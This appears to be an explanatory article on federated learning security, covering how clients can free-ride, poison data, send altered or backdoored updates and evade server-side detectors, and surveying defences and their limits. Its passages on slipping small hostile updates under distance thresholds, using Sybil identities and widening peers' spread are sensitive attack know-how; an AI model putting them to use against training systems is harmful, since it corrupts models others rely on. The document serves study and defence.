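# Detecting whether participants in federated and decentralised learning follow the training protocol

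## What is a participant asked to do, and what does the server see?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model without moving the training data. An organiser sends the model to the machines that hold the data, and each machine trains it for a while and sends back only the resulting changes. A *participant* is any machine or organisation that contributes computation to a shared training run. Participants that take instructions from a central *server* are its *clients*. A client's *update* is the change in the model that it reports after training. In decentralised learning there is no central server, and participants exchange results among themselves.

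Federated learning suits data that nobody can gather in one place. Medical records are a standard example, because there may be many patients in total but their records are scattered across many health systems (Boutros, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). The server that combines the participants' updates cannot watch them being computed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes training across a fleet of unreliable devices with "private, uninspectable datasets". Any participant may depart from the prescribed procedure through fault, laziness or malice. Such a departure is called a *deviation*, and the server has to detect it without seeing the participant's data or computation.

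### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current model. Each client splits its own examples into batches of a prescribed size and, for every batch, moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error. After a prescribed number of passes through its data the client sends back the result, along with the number of examples it trained on. The server then takes a weighted mean. If client k reports the update uₖ and the count nₖ, and n is the sum of all counts, the new model w′ follows from the old model w by

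w′ = w + Σ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 1.00, and three clients train it. Client A has 100 examples, B has 300 and C has 600. All three train honestly and report changes of +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1. The mean weighted by number of examples is (100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3 + 600 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.20, so the parameter moves to 1.20.

The largest of these honest updates is five times the smallest because the clients hold *heterogeneous data*, usually called non-IID. Their examples come from different users or patients, so training on them moves the model in different directions. Under the definition that McMahan and colleagues use, a client's error on its own examples may be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the error over all clients' examples.

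If client A misreports while B and C stay honest, B and C together contribute 0.15 to the mean, and A contributes a tenth of whatever number it sends.

| What client A does | Update reported | Count claimed | A's weight | Weighted mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trains honestly | +0.5 | 100 | 10% | +0.20 |
| Returns the model unchanged | 0 | 100 | 10% | +0.15 |
| Cancels the other two | −1.5 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
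| Reverses the step | −3.5 | 100 | 10% | −0.20 |
| Inflates its count | +0.5 | 1,100 | 55% | +0.35 |
| Inflates its count further | +0.5 | 9,100 | 91% | +0.47 |
| Inflates its count and flips the sign | −0.5 | 1,100 | 55% | −0.20 |

Plain averaging sets no limit on the update, so even the smallest client can move the mean to any value. With an honest count, however, A needs a conspicuous update of −3.5, seven times the size of its true update, to reverse the step. By reporting a false count, as in the last row, A reverses the step just as thoroughly with an update no larger than its true one.

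*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls this a weight attack and points out that clients declare the size of their data "without any verification". The signal processing survey *Federated Learning* (2021) treats it as a challenge peculiar to federated learning, because a false count corrupts how the server processes a contribution as well as the contribution itself. The server could ignore the counts and weight all clients equally. In the honest round that would give 0.30 instead of 0.20, because A's 100 examples would count as much as C's 600.

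### What reaches the server

At the end of the round, the server has the model it sent out, the arrival time of each reply, the update in each reply and the count each client claimed. It records the model and the arrival times itself, but relies on the clients to report the updates and counts honestly.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for Android phones, which works this way. In the paper's pseudo-code, each phone counts its data, multiplies its update by that count and returns both the product and the count. In the example, A would return 50 and 100, B 90 and 300, and C 60 and 600. The server would add up the products and the counts separately, then divide 200 by 1,000. The phones also log how long training ran, how much memory it used and which errors occurred. Engineers used these logs to find faults, including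 training that ran when it should not have. But the logs also come from devices that the engineers "neither control nor have access to".

Nearly all the evidence that would settle whether a client followed instructions stays with the client. The server does not see the data, the code that actually ran, the number of training steps, or the random seed, which determines things like the order in which a program shuffles examples. With batches of 10 examples and five passes through the data, the protocol prescribes 50 steps for A, 150 for B and 300 for C. If C stops after 30, it can still send an update, and an honest client with unusual data might have sent the same one. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing clients, assumes a public training configuration that fixes the algorithm, its settings, the handling of data and the randomness, but a server can specify all of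 these without being able to observe whether the client used them.

Many systems deliberately show the server even less. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. In the example, the server would receive the totals 200 and 1,000 and could still compute the mean of 0.20, but it could not tell who had contributed what. This protects privacy, because an update can leak the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues note that in one simple kind of text model, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. But a server that sees only the total cannot look for deviations by comparing one client with another, so Avent and colleagues count secure aggregation among the things that make defence harder.

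### Phones, hospitals, peers and strangers

The setting determines how far the server can make up for this with other knowledge, such as who its clients are and how they behaved last time.

In large fleets of phones, the server has very little information about each participant. According to Avent and colleagues, a fleet typically has a million to ten billion devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. Each phone will probably take part in a training task only once, and the server cannot address it by name, so no track record builds up. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented case. Bonawitz and colleagues report that its next-word model, with about 1.4 million parameters, was trained over 3,000 rounds in five days, using data from 1.5 million users. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple built a comparable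 system for Siri and its own keyboard. The paper is about Google's redesigned system, which moves training from the phones to protected hardware on the server side.

When the participants are institutions, there are perhaps 2 to 100 clients, each known by name and present in most rounds. Daly and colleagues mention systems that train on records from several hospitals, and others that train fraud detectors on data from several banks. At the small end, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained a model on Danish and Norwegian registry data in *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, a feasibility study without clinical use. Because identities are known, a hospital can be held to a contract. But each client also has far more influence on the model. Avent and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls one phone may be insignificant, while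 one who controls an institution could do enormous damage.

Peers can also train without a server. Each participant takes a training step on its own data and then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours. Over many exchanges, the models gradually become more alike. No one holds the global model or sees all the updates, so each peer has to judge its neighbours by what they send. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) covers another variant, in which a blockchain replaces the server. Selected participants do the averaging and record the result in a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed.

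Finally, in open runs over the internet, strangers lend their hardware to train a shared model, often a language model. These runs are the most exposed to *Sybil identities*, which are multiple identities controlled by one party. Suppose client A in the example registers ten more identities, and all eleven claim 100 examples and report +0.5. The mean is then +0.35, the same as if A had claimed 1,100 examples itself, but each count looks modest. Any system that lets clients join and leave freely is vulnerable to this, and a rule that trusts the majority is reliable only if the system can tell which identities belong to the same party.

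### Five kinds of deviation

Lateness and faulty computation are mostly accidental. A participant can benefit from free-riding, altered updates or false data, though false data can also be a mistake.

**Dropping out or arriving late.** This is common on phones, and it is the only deviation the server detects without a special check. In Google's system, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out on average because of errors, lost connections or owners picking up their phones, so the server invited 130% of the number it needed. Bonawitz and colleagues report a log of roughly 1.5 million training sessions, in which 75% ended in an accepted upload, 2% were interrupted, and 22% finished training but reported after the server had closed the round, so their results were not used. Participants gain nothing by dropping out or arriving late, but the model may perform worse if slow phones belong to a particular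 kind of user.

**Faulty computation.** A bug may invert the pixels of every image or run words together before training starts. An engineer in a data centre could find the bug by looking at the examples, but a federated server cannot see them. Avent and colleagues judge such failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes both accidents and sabotage with one formula, in which the server receives α·w plus random noise, where w is the honestly trained model and α lies between −1 and 1. The noise represents a fault, and α = −1 represents a client that deliberately flips the sign of its parameters. The formula is convenient for proofs, but it understates the harm faults can do, because inverted pixels would push the model in a consistent direction and random noise does not.

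**Free-riding.** A free-rider skips the training and submits an update that looks like the result of it. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), who introduced the idea in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, argue that if participants earn a reward or the right to use the final model, a client without any data has reason to invent an update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) adds two other motives, worry about privacy and too little computing power. The simplest method, which Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) analyse in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, is to return the model unchanged, as in the second row of the table. Simple countermeasures detect this, so a more careful free-rider adds noise, or sends the difference between two consecutive earlier global models. If the parameter in the example had risen from 0.75 to 1.00 in the previous round,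 A could report a plausible +0.25 without using any data. A milder form, which Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, is to train on a small data set but claim it is large to collect a bigger reward.

A client may send **an altered update**, a number chosen to change what the model learns. It may want to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong answers in a few chosen cases and work normally otherwise. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Raj and colleagues mention clients that are selfish rather than hostile, and replace part of the model so that it fits their own data best at the expense of everyone else's. Researchers who want a defence to work whatever the motive assume *Byzantine participants*, which may send anything, including, in the worst case, whatever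 does the most harm. Such participants may even know the honest updates. In the table, A needs to know what B and C will report so that it can choose −1.5, the value that cancels them exactly.

**Faithful computation on false data.** In *data poisoning*, a client runs the prescribed program exactly, but on examples with swapped labels or invented content. This can be accidental, as when a user mislabels an example by tapping the wrong button, or done for gain. Bonawitz and colleagues worry about content farms that steer a model with ordinary, uncompromised phones. Data poisoning gives an attacker less control than writing the update directly, because the false data must first pass through honest training. But the attacker needs no access to the training software, and Avent and colleagues suggest that many more clients may be in a position to do it.

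Su and colleagues set out to verify *execution integrity*, which means that an update results from running the prescribed computation on a stated input. This does not cover poisoned data, so a client that trains faithfully on swapped labels would pass even a perfect check of its computation.

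## Why can an update not show whether it was computed as instructed?

A server operator who says that a hospital "followed the protocol" usually combines three separate claims. The *execution claim* is that the prescribed program ran on some fixed input and produced this update, which Su and colleagues call execution integrity. The *ownership claim* is that the input was the hospital's own records, rather than a downloaded data set, another client's data or invented data. The *truth claim* is that the records are correct.

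Any one of these three claims can fail while the other two hold. If a hospital runs the exact program on an accurate public data set instead of its own records, only the ownership claim fails. If it uses its own records but a spreadsheet error has shifted the column of diagnoses down by one row, only the truth claim fails. If it uses its own accurate records but stops after 30 of 300 training steps, only the execution claim fails. The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because an update by itself settles none of the claims, and a check may settle one without providing any evidence about the others.

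### Many inputs give the same update

Write the update as a function of everything that goes into it:

u = T(w, D, r)

Here T is the prescribed training program, w the model the server sent out, D the client's data, r the random choices made during training, and u the update the client returns. The server knows T, w and u but never sees D or r, so it can at most check whether some D and r exist for which T would produce u. If none exist, the client certainly deviated. If some do, the client may have trained honestly, or it may have picked u first and never trained at all. Inspecting an update is therefore more useful when T can produce fewer of the possible vectors.

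If a model has only one parameter, any number a participant reports is the correct gradient for some data set of one example. Suppose the model has parameter w and predicts w·x for an input x, and its error on an example (x, y) is the squared difference (wx − y)². Training uses the gradient, the slope of this error as w changes, which is 2x(wx − y). At w = 1 and x = 1, the gradient is 2(1 − y). For any number g, the example with x = 1 and y = 1 − g/2 therefore has gradient g.

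The same is true of client A in the previous section, whose model had a single parameter at 1.00 and who reported values ranging from +0.5 to −3.5. If A takes one training step with a step size of 0.5, its update is −0.5 times the gradient, which equals y − 1.

| What client A really did | Update reported | Example with x = 1 that explains it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained honestly | +0.5 | y = 1.5 |
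| Returned the model unchanged | 0 | y = 1 |
| Cancelled the other two clients | −1.5 | y = −0.5 |
| Reversed the step | −3.5 | y = −2.5 |

A client that skips training and returns the model unchanged sends the same update as an honest client whose data the model already fits. Different data sets can also produce the same update. For instance, two examples with y = 1 and y = 2 have the same average gradient as a single example with y = 1.5.

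A server can rule out some explanations for an update if it knows the range of the data. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, y cannot be −2.5, but the example x = 2, y = 0.25 also has a gradient of 7 and so could produce the same update of −3.5. No permitted data can now give an update above +1 or below −4, so a client that reports −100 did not compute its update as instructed. Seeing the same client repeatedly narrows the possibilities further. If A always trained on all of the same examples, the server could predict its third update from the first two. But clients draw their batches at random, their data change, and a phone may not take part again.

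Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove a general version of this for convex models, whose error surface is bowl-shaped, as in linear and logistic regression. In their setting, each user keeps a personal model, and a penalty ties it to a shared one. If a user can steer the shared model to a target by sending invented gradients that converge, the user could also have brought it as close to that target as desired by following the protocol on a suitably chosen data set. The server can discard any gradient that no personal model could have produced, but with one common penalty every vector is possible, and with another the possible vectors fill a ball of fixed radius, so the server can reject a gradient only for its length. A user with fabricated data could even hand over all of it and prove that the computation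 was correct. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that in a task such as content moderation, where people disagree about the right answers, such a user can always maintain that the data are honest.

With deep networks, an invented gradient may not exactly match any possible training data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that a small colour photograph from a standard test collection consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network. Real examples can therefore produce only some of the vectors a client could send. The server has no simple way to check whether a gradient is one of these, because it would have to search through possible data. An attacker can also look for images whose gradients come close to the one it wants. Bouaziz and colleagues did this in a setting chosen to favour the attacker,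 who knew the model and could make new images at every step. They reduced an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. The images were generally less effective than the invented gradients they imitated, but they were still legal training examples, so even a perfect test of whether a gradient could come from real data would have accepted them.

### Forged training records

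Research on deleting data from trained models has measured how freely one can swap the data behind an update in a real network. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether a company could prove that it had not trained on a particular person's record. The company might publish a training log with each state of the model and the batch of examples that led to the next one, so that an auditor could repeat every step. Thudi and colleagues showed that the company can replace a batch that contains the record with one that does not and still get almost the same step, a substitution they call *forging*.

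Two large batches from the same source tend to have similar gradients, even if they share no examples, because a batch gradient is an average. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples differs from their mean by ε or more with a probability of at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.2, this bound is 25% for 100 examples and 0.25% for 10,000. Both batch gradients are therefore likely to be close to the mean, and so to each other.

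Thudi and colleagues tested whether they could closely reproduce a training step without using a particular image from the original batch. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Their crude method was to draw many random batches without that image and keep the one whose step came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the two resulting models were about one millionth apart. When they could draw on only 1,000 images in total, the gap stayed below one ten-thousandth. They concluded that an auditor cannot establish what data went into a model from the model or the record of its successive states, and has to examine the training process itself.

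This bears mainly on the ownership claim. A forger reproduces a genuine step with other data of the same kind, which is very different from finding data to explain a hostile vector. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) also found the forgeries much easier to expose than they had seemed. Repeating a training step on the same data gives slightly different numbers each time, because graphics processors may add in a different order and round differently. At ordinary precision, this noise never exceeded about one millionth. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the noise at two of the three numerical precisions tested, and 100 times larger at the third. The forgeries came close to the noise only when the forger swapped a single example in a batch of 100 and the training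 used low-precision arithmetic, and even then not consistently.

Suliman and colleagues also asked when two different batches have exactly the same gradient. For a fully connected network that sorts inputs into classes, a single example with a definite label never shares its gradient with another. (The one-parameter model above differs because its gradient is a single number, too little to determine both x and y.) Larger batches can match. If each example has d numbers, the batch has b examples and the first layer has h units, infinitely many matching batches exist whenever

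d·b > h·(d + b)

For 32 images of digits, each with 784 pixels, and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. Suliman and colleagues constructed a forgery for this case that was accurate to about one ten-millionth. With 100 units the right side would be 81,600, so the theorem would no longer apply. The matching images may also need pixel values that no image file can hold. Finding matching images with valid pixel values is hard, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible.

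This does little to help a federated server. The verifier that exposes a forgery has the batch and the model from before the step, and it repeats that one step. The server has only the combined result of client A's 50 steps. It does not ask for a record of those steps, so A does not need to forge one.

### An honest client with rare data

A server that cannot compare an update with the data behind it can still compare the update with those of other clients. This requires some idea of what an honest update looks like in the current round. When all clients hold samples from the same population, honest updates cluster, so an outlier is suspicious. If the clients' data are heterogeneous, however, honest updates also differ from one another, and an outlier is no longer a reliable sign that a client deviated from the protocol.

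Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, describe a case in which an honest client is outnumbered. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and then added clients holding images of the digit 1 that they had labelled as 7. With one such client, the final model misclassified 35.9% of the 1s as 7s. With two, it misclassified 96.2% of them as 7s and got none right, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. In the second case, the honest client with images of a 1 was outnumbered two to one, so a server that trusted the majority would have excluded the only correct source for that digit. Random sampling adds to the difficulty because each client trains on a different random batch every time, so honest updates vary from round to round, and they vary more when batches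 are small. Fung and colleagues note that the server also cannot rely on a client to use the prescribed batch size.

Mistaking rare data for misconduct can reduce a model's accuracy even when nobody misbehaves. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients and no attackers, and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%. Three rules that favour typical updates reached between 80.4% and 89.9%, although all three had come within about a percentage point of averaging when every client held the same mix of digits. In effect, their models learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. A fourth rule, which shortens unusual updates without discarding them, lost no accuracy, so the loss is avoidable in at least some cases. It is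 still common enough that *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls it the "robustness tax".

Like distance, other signals can fail to separate honest updates from malicious ones. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which some defences looked for signs of overfitting, meaning that an update fits its own examples too closely. These defences became less effective on heterogeneous data because honest updates showed the same signs.

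Karimireddy and colleagues also devised an attack in which the clients' only false claim is that their updates came from their own data. Five of 25 clients copied the update of one honest client. Each copy was a correct result of running the prescribed program on real data, so its content contained no error, but the copied client's data counted six times. Under this attack, accuracy on heterogeneous data fell to 37.3% with one selection rule, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging. A server could search for exact duplicates, but the copiers could avoid detection by adding a little noise.

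Because the server can't distinguish a malicious update from an honest one computed on rare data, every training method has a minimum error. Suppose nine clients report 0 and a tenth reports +1. The mean of the honest updates is 0 if the tenth client is malicious, and 0.1 if it is honest but has rare data. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any estimate it makes will be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. More generally, if a fraction f of the clients report the value a and the rest report 0, the unavoidable error is at least f·a/2. If all the clients are honest, their updates have a variance of f(1 − f)a², usually written ζ², so for small f the squared error is at least about f·ζ²/4.

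Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for training as a whole. If a fraction f of clients are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a final gradient with squared length below some constant times f·ζ², however long it runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives a similar limit, also from two training problems that have different solutions but look the same to the server. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible without assuming some limit on how much honest clients differ.

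The bound describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues propose a way to avoid it. A model with enough parameters may fit every honest client's data at once, which they consider realistic for modern networks. As training nears that point, all honest gradients shrink towards zero, so a large update stands out. However, their guarantee also requires the disagreement among honest clients to shrink as the overall gradient does, and it allows less disagreement when there are more attackers. The server cannot verify this condition without knowing which clients are honest.

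### Does a good filter make collaboration pointless?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) go further in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*. They use two games to argue that a participant who could reliably recognise bad updates would not need other participants.

In the distinguishing game, a challenger secretly picks a benign or malicious update and shows it to a participant. The participant scores the update using its own data and perhaps other information, such as the updates of others. It accepts the update if the score is below a threshold δ, and wins if it has judged correctly. In the learning game, the participant must use only its own data to produce a model almost as good as the best one anybody could train with complete knowledge of the task. A participant's *advantage* measures its success in each game, and is 1 if it always wins. Raynal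 and Troncoso define a participant's *learning potential* as how much its advantage in the learning game would rise if it had everyone's data. This potential is large for a hospital with few patients and almost zero for one that already holds ample, representative records.

Their first theorem concerns checks that score an update by its distance from some reference, such as the average update or the participant's own. If such a check has an advantage of exactly 1, the participant also wins the learning game every time. Under a perfect check, every update within δ of the reference is benign and every update outside is malicious, so the participant could generate good updates itself by picking points inside that region and combine them into an excellent model. A participant with anything left to learn must therefore sometimes misjudge an update with such a check.

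The proof in the paper is a sketch, and two of its steps need more support. It treats harmless updates as helpful, but returning the model unchanged is harmless and contributes nothing. It also gives the participant information in the distinguishing game that is not available in the learning game. A server that takes its reference from an honest majority may judge updates well because of what the majority sent, so its success is little evidence of what it could have learned alone.

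Even if the theorem holds, it applies only to perfect discrimination. It does not cover a check that errs once in 10,000 updates, which has an advantage below 1 but would be excellent for most purposes. The game also defines "malicious" by an update's effect on the model, so a free-rider whose invented update does no damage would count as benign. A participant could therefore win the game every time and still not know whether anyone had executed the program.

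The second theorem covers checks that apply an update and measure how the model then behaves, for instance by counting its errors on test examples. Raynal and Troncoso argue that the better a participant can learn alone, the better it can check updates this way. A participant whose examples represent the whole task well can judge updates accurately, but it can also train a good model from the same examples. If its examples leave out part of the task, it has much to learn from others about that part and cannot judge what they send. For example, a hospital that has never treated children cannot tell whether an update has improved or worsened the model's predictions for children.

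That last point is convincing, and it is the most important one for heterogeneous data. The theorem's claim that the two advantages are "proportional" is stronger than the sketch supports, because judging a model often takes far less data than training one. A thousand representative test images can measure an accuracy of around 90% to within about two percentage points. They may be far too few to train a good classifier, but they would show that an update had lowered accuracy by 20 points. The trade-off is mild when the damage shows everywhere, and becomes severe when it is confined to cases the checker has never seen.

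In an MNIST experiment with ten participants, Raynal and Troncoso gave one of them varying amounts of data and had it judge the others' updates with two behaviour-based checks. All the participants were honest, and an update counted as bad if it scored worse than a threshold on the full data set. When the judging participant held a representative tenth of the training images, it accepted 31.5% of the bad updates with one check and 36.9% with the other. When it had seen only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted were bad. Many of the bad updates were close to the threshold, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the same checks would miss gross sabotage. However, an attacker who shaped its updates to pass could get them accepted more often than these honest participants did by accident.

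### Small steps add up

A check that accepts any update within a distance δ of its reference limits the damage of a single round, but over τ rounds an attacker can contribute a total shift of up to δ·τ. Moving the model a distance L therefore takes about L/δ rounds. Suppose the server in the running example rejects every update larger than 0.5 in magnitude. This blocks both the −1.5 and the −3.5, but client A can still send −0.5 each time. With its weight of 10%, it moves the parameter by −0.05 per round and by −1.0 over 20 rounds, unless the other clients' updates offset this.

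If an attacker adds an error of size δ at each of τ steps, the total error is at most δ·τ. It is usually smaller, because honest gradients grow as the model gets worse and partly correct it. A hundred errors in the same direction add up to 100δ before any correction, compared with typically about 10δ for honest errors of the same size in random directions. Lowering the threshold for accepting updates slows the attacker, but it also slows honest clients.

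Raynal and Troncoso tested this on MNIST with three distance-based defences and 20 users, 2 of them adversarial, over 50 passes through the data. The adversaries calculated which updates would make the average equal a target they chose, just as client A chose −1.5 to cancel B and C. Their target was a useless model with every parameter set to zero. The attack works best if the adversaries see everyone else's updates before sending their own, though they can also estimate those updates from earlier rounds.

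When the users held different kinds of data, they learned nothing under any of the three defences, and the model drifted towards the adversaries' target, nearly reaching it under one defence. When the users held similar data, they did learn, and the model approached the target more slowly. Raynal and Troncoso expect that the attack would have succeeded eventually, but they are extrapolating from the trend over 50 passes.

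They then varied the threshold, δ, of one defence. At δ = 0.5 the adversaries made little progress, but honest users did not learn in the time available even without an attack. At δ = 5 honest users learned quickly without an attack, but under attack the adversaries had almost complete control just before the fiftieth pass. At δ = 1 both the honest users' learning and the adversaries' control were intermediate. Letting each user set the threshold from the spread of its neighbours' updates worked worse, because the adversaries could deliberately widen that spread, and they nearly tripled the threshold by doing so.

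In the most instructive experiment, ten users, two of them malicious, trained a model to predict diabetes from patient records. Each user held between 39 and 80 records drawn from the same population, which should have favoured the defences. Under all three defences, the final model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Its error rate was 32% because 32% of the test patients had the disease. This matched the best result in the study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso had reproduced, so judged by error rate, the defences appeared to have worked.

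A check based on the error rate would have passed these models, whereas counting the diabetics they identified would have shown that they found none. The result also depends on the task, since even the original study's best model was no more accurate overall than always predicting no diabetes. In another test, 11 simulated cars, one of them adversarial, learned to steer from photographs of the road. Two of the defences produced a model that always steered straight ahead. The typical steering error was more than twice that of the original study, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for only a tenth as long, so the attack may not account for all of the difference.

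These experiments show that the three defences fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Imperfect filters are still useful, though. A limit on the size of updates stops a client from drastically changing the model in a single round, catches many faults, and forces an attacker to keep cheating for longer. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that the remaining risk may be acceptable in advertising, but not in medicine.

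### What would settle the question?

The ambiguity in u = T(w, D, r) arises because the client can choose the data D and random seed r after the fact. The client can prevent this by publishing a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes both in advance without revealing them. The checker then only has to test whether the committed data and seed produce the update, which it can do by rerunning part of the training or verifying a cryptographic proof from the client. Alternatively, the client can train on a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran.

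These methods address the execution claim. If client A commits to the single example y = −2.5 and trains on it faithfully, its update of −3.5 will pass. The commitment only stops A from inventing a new example each round to suit the current model. Checking the ownership claim requires something that ties the records to their source, and Farhadkhani and colleagues argue for training only on cryptographically signed data. They add that even authentic users may have reasons to misreport. To check the truth claim, the checker needs independent knowledge of what the data describe, such as a set of trusted examples for testing the model. Data that the checker knows can also help with execution. The server can give a client a batch for which it has already computed the right update and compare the client's update with it, provided the client cannot tell that batch from ordinary work.

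## How well does comparing updates expose a deviating client?

Comparing updates is popular partly because, unlike commitments, proofs and protected hardware, it requires nothing extra from the client. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, classified the published defences against poisoned updates and found that most run on the server before it averages the updates. Any such defence needs an estimate of what an honest update would have looked like. The server can base that estimate on the other clients' updates, the same client's past updates, its own data, or results from clients who test the new model.

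### What the server compares an update with

The most direct method compares each update with the others from the same round. A detector called FLAME clusters the updates and flags those that fall outside the main group. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) first compresses each update to a few features, in which harmful updates are supposed to stand out more clearly. Both approaches require that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble each other. The second condition fails when the data differ too much between clients.

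Comparing a client with its own past avoids part of this problem, because a hospital with unusual patients has them in every round. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLDetector, which predicts a client's next model from earlier ones and flags the client if its models keep differing from the predictions over several rounds. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposes attestedFL, which checks whether a client's behaviour is consistent with training. The client's model should approach the global model at a reasonable speed, its successive models should point in increasingly similar directions, and its errors on a few examples held by the server should not grow. attestedFL excludes a client that fails any of these three tests.

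Both methods need the same clients to take part round after round, so they suit hospitals and banks but are of little use for a fleet of phones. They also need time to start detecting. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) point out in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that FLDetector's published code begins detection only at round 20 or 50, depending on the data set. A client that works steadily towards a backdoor from the first round can go undetected because its history is consistent, which is why Al Mallah and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who only want to ruin the model.

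FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' defence against Sybil identities, penalises clients for being too similar rather than, as is usual, too different. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and computes the *cosine similarity* of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a model with two parameters, totals of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client, here 0.04, and further steps rescale the weights and push them towards 0 or 1. This works only if honest clients differ from each other more than the false identities do. It worked in the experiments, even with 10 honest clients and 990 false identities that had the same mislabelled digits. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was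 no second attacker with similar updates.

The server may also hold some trustworthy data. In FLTrust, it trains on a small data set and trusts each client according to how closely the direction of the client's update matches that of its own. FedVal, by Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), tests each client's model on the server's examples and gives more weight to the models that perform well. It does not need an honest majority, and Valadi and colleagues report that it withstood attacks by 80% of the participating clients. Ten examples per class could be enough, which supports the earlier point that judging a model takes far less data than training one. But the server's examples have to cover everything the clients' data cover, which Dou and colleagues consider unrealistic when the data never leave the clients.

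BaFFLe, by Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), relies on clients to judge each new model. After each round, the server sends the new model and a series of earlier ones to ten clients chosen at random. Each client measures on its own data how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next, and votes against the new model if the latest change differs too much from the earlier ones. If at least q clients object, the server discards the round. Because the voters see only the combined model, BaFFLe is compatible with secure aggregation but cannot identify which client caused a bad round.

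The choice of q depends on how many voters lie and how many honest voters misjudge the model. Suppose 2 of the 10 are malicious and 80% of the other 8 judge correctly. Up to 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 voters may object to a good model and 6.4 will object to a bad one, so any q from 4 to 6 works. If only 60% of the honest voters judge correctly, no threshold works, because up to 5.2 voters may object to a good model and only 4.8 will object to a bad one.

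Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an attacker who wanted cars in front of striped backgrounds to be classified as birds. With a history of 20 models, the voting clients caught every attempt and rejected 2% to 3% of clean rounds. A server that ran the same test alone on its own data also caught every attempt but rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, BaFFLe missed every attack with a history of 10 models but caught every attack with a history of 20.

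### A detector in two stages

The method in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* combines several of these comparisons. Han, Wu and colleagues first called it CustodianFL in the version they presented under the same title at a workshop in February 2026. The method is designed for settings where attacks are rare, so the first stage only decides whether the second should run.

In the first stage, the server uses cosine similarity to compare each client's new model with the last global model and with the model that client sent in the previous round. To save computation, it compares only one layer, which in the FEMNIST network holds 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. The second stage runs if any similarity is below a threshold of 0.5. It also runs in the first round, when there is no previous round to compare with.

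In the second stage, each client's score is the distance between its model and the last global model. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the scores and removes only the clients whose scores exceed μ + λσ.

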